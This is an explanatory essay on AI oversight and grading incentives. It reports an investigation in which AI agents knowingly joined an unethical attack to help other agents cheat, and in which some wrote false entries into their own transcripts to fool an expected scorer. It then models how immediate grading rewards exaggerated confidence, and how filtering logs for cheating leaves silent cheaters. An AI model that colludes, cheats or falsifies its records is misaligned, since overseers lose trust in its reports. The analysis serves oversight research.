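The agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined in because they thought it would help the group cheat, and because they were generally inclined to help other agents. Nobody could have learned this from a log of inputs, outputs and times.

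The agents also believed that the scorer would read the transcript of their actions and fail them if they had cheated, although OpenAI had not set up such a check. At least 20 per cent of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained false entries. All the false entries that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests, though they could have missed more skilful ones. This is closer to window dressing by fund managers than to the conformity in Prat's model, because the agents wanted to change what the scorer would see rather than what they did.

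The agents were much less concerned with hiding their reasoning, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read that too. Wijk and colleagues are not sure why. One of their guesses is that the agents had learned not to worry about it because OpenAI tries not to train on reasoning. That would be encouraging for anyone who wants candid records, but the agents may instead have learned from the published description of the test, or from general knowledge, that such scorers usually ignore reasoning.

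The investigation had several weaknesses. The transcripts were so long that the researchers relied on AI agents to read most of them. These reading agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and they often accepted the attackers' point of view uncritically. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report and allowed only thirty direct quotations from the reasoning. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from the cuts they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. The agreed questions also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, so the records give some evidence of the attacking agents' goals but don't explain how the agents acquired them.

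The investigators had something like career concerns of their own, because METR needs good relations with AI companies to do its work. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by the report's conclusions. A legal right of access would reduce that pressure, because investigators would not need an invitation.

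### Four ways to use a forecaster's log

Suppose a shop asks an AI model every week whether a supplier will deliver on time. The model gives the more likely outcome and its confidence, and a few weeks later the shop learns whether the forecast was right. The developer can train the model on these forecasts in several ways, and illustrative numbers show how much the choice matters.

Half of the possible versions of the model are able and half are poor. Able versions find strong evidence in 50 per cent of weeks and are then right 96 per cent of the time. Poor versions rate the evidence as strong in 40 per cent of weeks, but are then right only 60 per cent of the time. In other weeks, both kinds are right 55 per cent of the time. Because a version cannot determine which kind it is, its honest confidence is 80 per cent when the evidence looks strong and 55 per cent when it looks weak.

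**Results only.** A program compares each forecast with the outcome, records a penalty and deletes everything else. The penalty is

(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the forecast outcome happens and 0 if it does not. When the evidence is weak, the average penalty is 0.2475 for saying 55 per cent and 0.31 for saying 80. Training therefore favours the honest answer.

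Under immediate grading, an evaluator reads each forecast on the day it is made and scores the model on how likely she thinks it is to be competent. She expects honest forecasts, so she gives 56 points out of 100 for a forecast of 80 per cent and 45 for a forecast of 55 per cent. Training therefore rewards the model for forecasting 80 per cent every week, and the shop can no longer tell strong evidence from weak. These forecasts come true only 66 per cent of the time. The average penalty rises from 0.208 to 0.243, hardly better than the 0.25 the model would get by always forecasting 50 per cent.

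**Delayed access.** The evaluator waits for the outcome before she reads the forecast. She gives a forecast of 80 per cent 67 points if it proves right and 11 if it proves wrong. A forecast of 55 per cent gets 45 points whether it proves right or wrong. When the evidence is weak, exaggerating earns 42 points on average and honesty earns 45, so the forecaster no longer gains by exaggerating.

But this depends on the model's skills, as it did when the clinic opened its files late. If able versions find strong evidence in 60 per cent of weeks and poor ones in 30 per cent, confidence is a much better sign of ability. A model with weak evidence then scores 49 points on average for a confident forecast and 36 for a cautious one, so training favours exaggeration even though the evaluator knows the outcome.

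Under **investigation only**, the reward is the same as under results only, but the forecast, the data and the reasoning go into a log that the training software cannot read. If the shop runs out of stock after a confident forecast, an investigator can open the log and may find that the model had used last year's delivery timetable. Under results only, the developer would know only that the forecast had received a penalty of 0.64.

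| | What the reward depends on | Stated confidence when evidence is weak | Average penalty | What an investigator can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results only | Accuracy | 55% | 0.208 | Penalties |
| Immediate grading | Evaluator's opinion of the forecast | 80% | 0.243 | Everything, but the forecasts are exaggerated |
| Delayed access | Evaluator's opinion after the outcome | 55% with the first set of skills | 0.208 | Everything, though the evaluator's taste may have influenced it |
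| Investigation only | Accuracy | 55% | 0.208 | Everything |

Mathematically, the squared penalty is lowest on average when the stated probability matches the evidence, so an adviser rewarded for accuracy always does best by forecasting honestly. A log that never affects the reward cannot distort forecasts through the reward.

Other conclusions need evidence from real AI systems. Evaluators might not mistake confidence for ability, or might learn to correct for that mistake. Training a model only on its answers could still change its reasoning, because the same model writes both. A sealed log might fail to keep a model candid if the model expects someone to grade it anyway. The agents in OpenAI's test prepared for a check that did not exist. Researchers could train copies of one forecaster under each of the four arrangements, plant the same misleading hint in their data, and compare their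 accuracy and how often their reasoning reveals the hint.

Rewards for accuracy also arrive slowly. A forecast about the next ten years can't be checked against the outcome for ten years, so a developer may be tempted to grade it sooner. The developer can train the model on old questions instead, but the answers may already be in its training data.

### If nobody looks until harm is done

Keeping a log closed until something goes wrong protects the model's incentives, but it means a mistake is found only after it has harmed someone. Suppose one answer in ten contains the same reasoning mistake, but only one in 200 causes harm. The first harm will come after 200 answers on average, and about 20 of those will have contained the mistake. A reviewer who reads a random tenth of the logs and can recognise the mistake will find it after the model has given 100 answers on average.

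Reading logs early has worked in practice. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes a pre-release evaluation of GPT-5 in which an AI review of the model's reasoning detected many cases of cheating. Article 26 of the EU AI Act will also require organisations to monitor the high-risk systems they use and to suspend any that they have reason to think present a risk, which implies some reading before any harm occurs.

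The danger is that a developer who reads the logs will use them to choose between versions of a model. Suppose 20 of 100 versions cheat, and 10 of those 20 mention the cheating in their logged reasoning. Discarding those ten lowers the share that cheat from 20 per cent to 11 per cent, but the ten cheating versions that remain don't mention it, so the developer can no longer find them by reading the logs.

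The developer could instead use the ten revealing logs to find out why the versions cheat. If they cheat because some training tasks are impossible, the developer can fix or remove those tasks and retrain all the versions. That might also stop the ten that cheated without mentioning it.
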